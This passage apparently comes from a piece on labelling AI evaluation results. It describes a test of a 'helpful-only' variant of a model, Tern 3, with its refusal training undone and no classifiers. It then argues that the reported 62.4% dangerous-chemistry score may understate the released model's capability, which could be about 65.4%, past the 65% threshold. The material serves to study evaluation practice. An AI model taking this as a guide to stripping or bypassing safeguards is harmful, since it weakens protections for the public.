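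| Active safeguards | No refusal training (undone), system prompt, classifiers or fallback. Staff watched the isolated test machines but blocked no answers |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards | None, because the variant refused almost nothing |
| Refusals | 3 of 1,000 attempts, on two questions; graders marked them wrong, and two people checked all the answers marked as refusals |
| Risk question answered | What could someone do with stolen weights? |
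| Question not answered | What can a user get from the product? |

A label for the finished product would also need to include the classifiers' dates, separate counts of classifier blocks and model refusals, and the name of any fallback model with the share of attempts it answered.

The label does not include the score, so the company could publish the label and share the score only with a government institute. Suppose the company also publishes the score, 62.4%, and concludes that Tern 3 is below its threshold of 65%. The three refusals can't have made much difference, since counting them all as correct would raise the score only to 62.7%. The chemistry result is more troubling. The variant scored 3 points lower than the released model on harmless questions, and if retraining lowered its score on the dangerous ones by as much, the released weights would score about 65.4% without their refusals.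 This estimate is rough, but it puts the company's conclusion in doubt, and a reader who had only the score and the words "helpful-only" could not have made it.
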